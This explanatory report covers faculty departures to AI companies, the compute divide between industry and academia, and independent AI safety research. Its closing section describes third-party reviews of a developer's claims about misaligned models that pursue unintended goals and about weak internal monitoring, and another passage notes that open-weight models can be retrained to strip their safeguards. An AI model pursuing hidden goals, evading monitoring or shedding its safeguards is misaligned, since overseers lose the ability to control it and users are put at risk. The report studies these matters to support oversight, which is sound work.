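None of these studies retests the startup result. Akcigit and colleagues and Miserocchi and colleagues both cite it, but neither examined whether students at the affected universities founded fewer companies. Their findings lend some support to the rival explanation that job offers drew students who knew deep learning away from startups. The ICLR result shows that companies reward this group for its research, but it doesn't show that offers improved for students at the universities that had lost professors, which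 the explanation also requires.

The job records also show that, among AI researchers whose main job was in academia, the share with a second job outside it rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, while it barely changed for scientists in general. The true level is probably higher, because the records omit most consulting income. The trend may have since reversed. Fortune (2025) reports that leading corporate labs used to let established academics keep part-time university posts, and that professors disagree about whether such arrangements have become rarer.

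### The departures of 2026

Akcigit and colleagues base their output estimates on moves made up to 2018, and Miserocchi and colleagues have the same limit because they need five years of data after each move. Neither study can show what researchers do after joining a company in the era of ChatGPT, and the six top firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The only evidence on the latest departures comes from press reports.

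*AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites a rough count by *The Atlantic* of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. That total may include people who left academia years ago, so it can't be compared with Gofman and Jin's 40 departures in a single year. 张's article *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* summarizes reporting by *The Information* on moves during 2026. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on academic leave in March, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta in July. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply and that he expected most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's research resources and return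 to working with graduate students who have little equipment.

AI companies are now hiring beyond computer science. According to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, Google and Anthropic have recruited three prominent economics professors since May 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs. The dean of Stanford's business school, which has two professors away this year, worries about losing more (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. These reports show that well-known people are leaving and that more disciplines are affected, but they don't count everyone who stayed or returned, so they can't establish a rate of departure.

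Universities can't match the highest salaries, and Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in their *Nature* essay, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, that universities shouldn't try. They say science depends more on teams and institutions than on stars, so universities should raise pay for graduate students and postdocs and limit it for the most prominent professors. They cite a study of publications from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger collaborations had more impact. The study is evidence for teamwork, but it doesn't show that a team can easily replace its leader, and Gofman and Jin's result for tenured deep-learning professors suggests that some people are hard to replace.

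The case for paying junior researchers more is stronger, because they make up most of the outflow. Sanders and Schneier report that, in a model from Jurowetzki and colleagues' 2025 study, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This gap is much larger than the sixfold difference between age groups in the Census data because it compares two extremes, but junior researchers move more in both. Sanders and Schneier also cite evidence that companies that allow publication can hire researchers for about 20% less than those that forbid it. Researchers therefore value the freedom to publish, but at much less than the 63% pay gain of those who moved to industry.

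## Computing power and independent AI safety research at universities

A university can keep its professors and still lack the hardware their research needs. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called unequal access to computing power the "compute divide", a term that now usually refers to the gap between industry and university researchers. This gap matters for independent AI safety research, meaning research on the risks and reliability of AI systems by people whose pay and permission to publish do not depend on the developer they study. Some of this research needs only a laptop and a paid account with an AI company, but some involves training a large model or examining its internal calculations.

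### The size of the gap

Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated the 2012 ImageNet result as an unanticipated shock. They used conferences outside AI, which deep learning had barely affected, to estimate how many papers each group of firms or universities would have published at AI conferences without the shock. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than this estimate, and the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

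These estimates capture the effect of deep learning as a whole, which made data and expertise more valuable along with compute. To isolate compute, Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in the papers and found that large firms wrote more about deep learning than universities did, but a paper's topic is only a rough guide to the hardware used. Elite universities also gained, which complicates the explanation because, according to Ahmed and Wahed, they too lacked the firms' compute and data. Firms mostly chose elite universities as research partners, which may have made up for some of the shortage.

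In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter for compute among models of the same period. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s.

The gap is much smaller for ordinary research. In 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams had. Only about 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. These figures come from a single conference, and the 29-fold gap in model size that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found for the same year covers only image-recognition models.

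Academics have a handful of GPUs, the graphics chips that train and run most AI models. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. They recruited this small sample through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so the percentages are approximate.

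They then estimated how long existing models would take to train on such hardware by timing a few training steps and extrapolating. The original developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. With better settings, four A100 GPUs would need 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. The table gives the number of days for three sizes of Pythia.

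| Parameters | 4 A100 GPUs | 8 A100 GPUs | 8 H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |

A well-equipped university group can train a small language model from scratch, which many academics had assumed was impossible. Training a model with 6.9 billion parameters would take four A100s almost half a year. Only 10% of respondents had any access to H100s, then the newest chips.

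Efficient settings can't keep up with the largest models. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, or growing roughly fivefold each year. They also report that the research group Epoch AI found no notable model from academia in 2024. Their figures for academic hardware still come from the 2024 survey, so those may be out of date.

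Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is close to $40 billion a year, nearly 900 times the $45.5 million that a US computing department at the 90th percentile spent on research in the latest year of Allen and Taufer's figures. Much of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed what any department can buy. The gap between departments is also widening, as research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while at the 25th percentile it stayed nearly flat.

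### Does more compute make research more influential?

Computing power is less closely tied to a paper's citations than these gaps might suggest. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded the GPUs reported in 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. Each year between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for at least 84% of all reported GPU power but only 27% to 32% of citations. After controls for year, conference and topic, ten times as much GPU power was associated with a citation rank about 3.5 percentile points higher.

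This is good evidence that academics with modest hardware can still write influential papers. It is weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter, because the data include only papers accepted by leading conferences and so leave out projects that groups abandoned for lack of GPUs. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs, and a list of GPUs doesn't show how long the researchers used them. Citations also measure attention from other researchers, and a safety test of a widely used model can be valuable even if few researchers cite it.

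### Public compute and company credits

The main American attempt to narrow the divide is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a partnership between the National Science Foundation (NSF) and companies including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. It began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot, Government Executive (2026) reports. NSF is now making it permanent, and in September 2026 it awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations center. By then the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

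The $35 million award covers operations and coordination but not research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the funding call. So the compute has to come from federal facilities, universities and the private partners, which number more than 25 by NSF's count. FedScoop reported in *NSF announces up to $35 million* that Congress had not authorized a full-scale version of the resource when NSF issued the call in 2025.

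Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that public compute go first to work that companies are likely to neglect, including safety, security and interpretability (the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its output). NAIRR's goals include "AI interpretability, security and trust", alongside faster scientific discovery and a larger AI workforce. But the published totals don't separate safety projects from the rest, so readers can't tell from them how much NAIRR has added to safety research. A national resource also doesn't automatically reach the universities with the least hardware. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on NSF's shared systems from 2014 to 2023.

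AI companies also offer academics free accounts and credits. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programs, six of them run by AI developers. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last. This omission matters more for safety research than for most other work, since a developer could let access lapse after an unwelcome finding. Seven programs published no measure of whether researchers used what they received.

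Universities can also cause delays. Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace for a research team but had to ask the university for permission to use it, because its policy required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had received only an automated ticket. One applicant's short wait isn't enough to tell how common such delays are, but they are one reason a count of awards may overstate the research that follows.

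### Cheaper tests

Falling prices have done more than any of these programs to help academics who want to test models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

One of the benchmarks is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model achieved it for $0.0004. For a test of 1,000 questions:

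January 2025: 1,000 × $0.30 = $300

Under 18 months later: 1,000 × $0.0004 = $0.40

A graduate student who could previously afford to run a test only once can now repeat it hundreds of times with different wording, which is often necessary to tell whether a behavior is stable or depends on the phrasing.

Cheap answers from existing models help researchers much less with training than with testing. Testers pay for a model's answers after the developer has already paid to train it. Researchers who train their own model must pay for the training themselves, and matching the leading models takes more and more compute. Cheap answers help with the audits that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want from academics, but do little for their hope that universities will build alternative models.

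The 13-fold figure can mislead even for testing, because the cheap model that matches an older one's score is a different model. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular new system deceives its users has to test that system, at its current price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell. Safety tests of AI agents, which may work on a task for hours, also cost far more than multiple-choice tests.

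Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can run, alter and inspect it. Researchers can trace which internal calculations lead to a false answer or retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment on exactly the same system. With a closed model, researchers see only the answers, and the company can change the model between two experiments. Google released BERT, an early open-weight language model, in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues report that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its variants more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

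Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap is wider for some abilities that matter to safety researchers. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. For most questions about how language models work, full access to the parameters is worth a delay of a few months, but the delay matters more to anyone trying to warn of a danger that appears first in the newest systems.

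Hardware still limits which models researchers can run. A parameter usually takes up two bytes, so four 80-gigabyte A100s can hold at most 160 billion parameters, and fewer in practice, because the calculations also need memory. Some leading open-weight models are larger. Smaller ones may be enough for many experiments, since a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer GPU were at most about a year behind the most advanced models. But outsiders cannot use open-weight models to learn what a company's unreleased systems do or how well its internal safeguards work.

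### From departing professors to safety research

The argument that AI brain drain weakens independent safety research holds only if four claims are true: faculty departures leave students knowing less about advanced AI, academic safety research needs that knowledge, safety work inside companies is not a full substitute, and nonprofits and government institutes don't make up for the loss. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

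The claim about students' knowledge has only indirect support, because Gofman and Jin measured startups. Safety research could even have increased despite their result, if some of the people who didn't found companies became researchers instead.

Some kinds of safety research need the lost knowledge more than others. Interpretability and experiments with training require detailed knowledge of deep learning, while an audit for racial bias may depend more on a well-designed set of test cases. Besiroglu and colleagues add that large training runs require specialist engineers, whom universities seldom employ, so a department could keep every professor and still be unable to do some of this work. None of the talent or compute studies compares the safety research of departments that lost AI professors with that of similar departments that kept them, so the link between departures and safety research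 is plausible but unmeasured.

There is better evidence that safety work inside companies is not a full substitute for independent research, and much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, which had seen unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR was more favorable about the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

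In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the danger from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. They, too, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. They saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An academic with only the public report could not have made that correction, however much compute the university had.

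These reviews concern one company's claims about its own models, so they can't show how reliable company safety research is in general. Company researchers can also study unreleased models that outsiders can't access. However, much of what they learn may stay private, since researchers publish far less after they move to industry.

The same reviews count against the claim that nobody outside universities can fill the gap, because METR is not a university. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. This is a real change from the earlier terms that covered Jurkovic and colleagues' review, under which Anthropic could have blocked publication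 or removed any passage, although it did neither. For the November review, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so.

Other evaluators are less independent. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluators and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Evaluators paid by the developer they examine may do careful work, but it isn't independent research in the sense used here. Government institutes avoid that conflict of interest. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models itself and funds outside researchers, including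 academics, through its Alignment Project.

A small nonprofit with good access to a company's latest model may therefore be more useful for checking the company's claims about it than a large computer science department without such access. Universities have other advantages. A professor can spend years on a question that no company or government has asked, and can study an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Universities also train many of the people whom METR and the government institutes need to hire. If faculty departures do leave students with less knowledge of advanced AI, these evaluators could eventually have trouble finding qualified staff.
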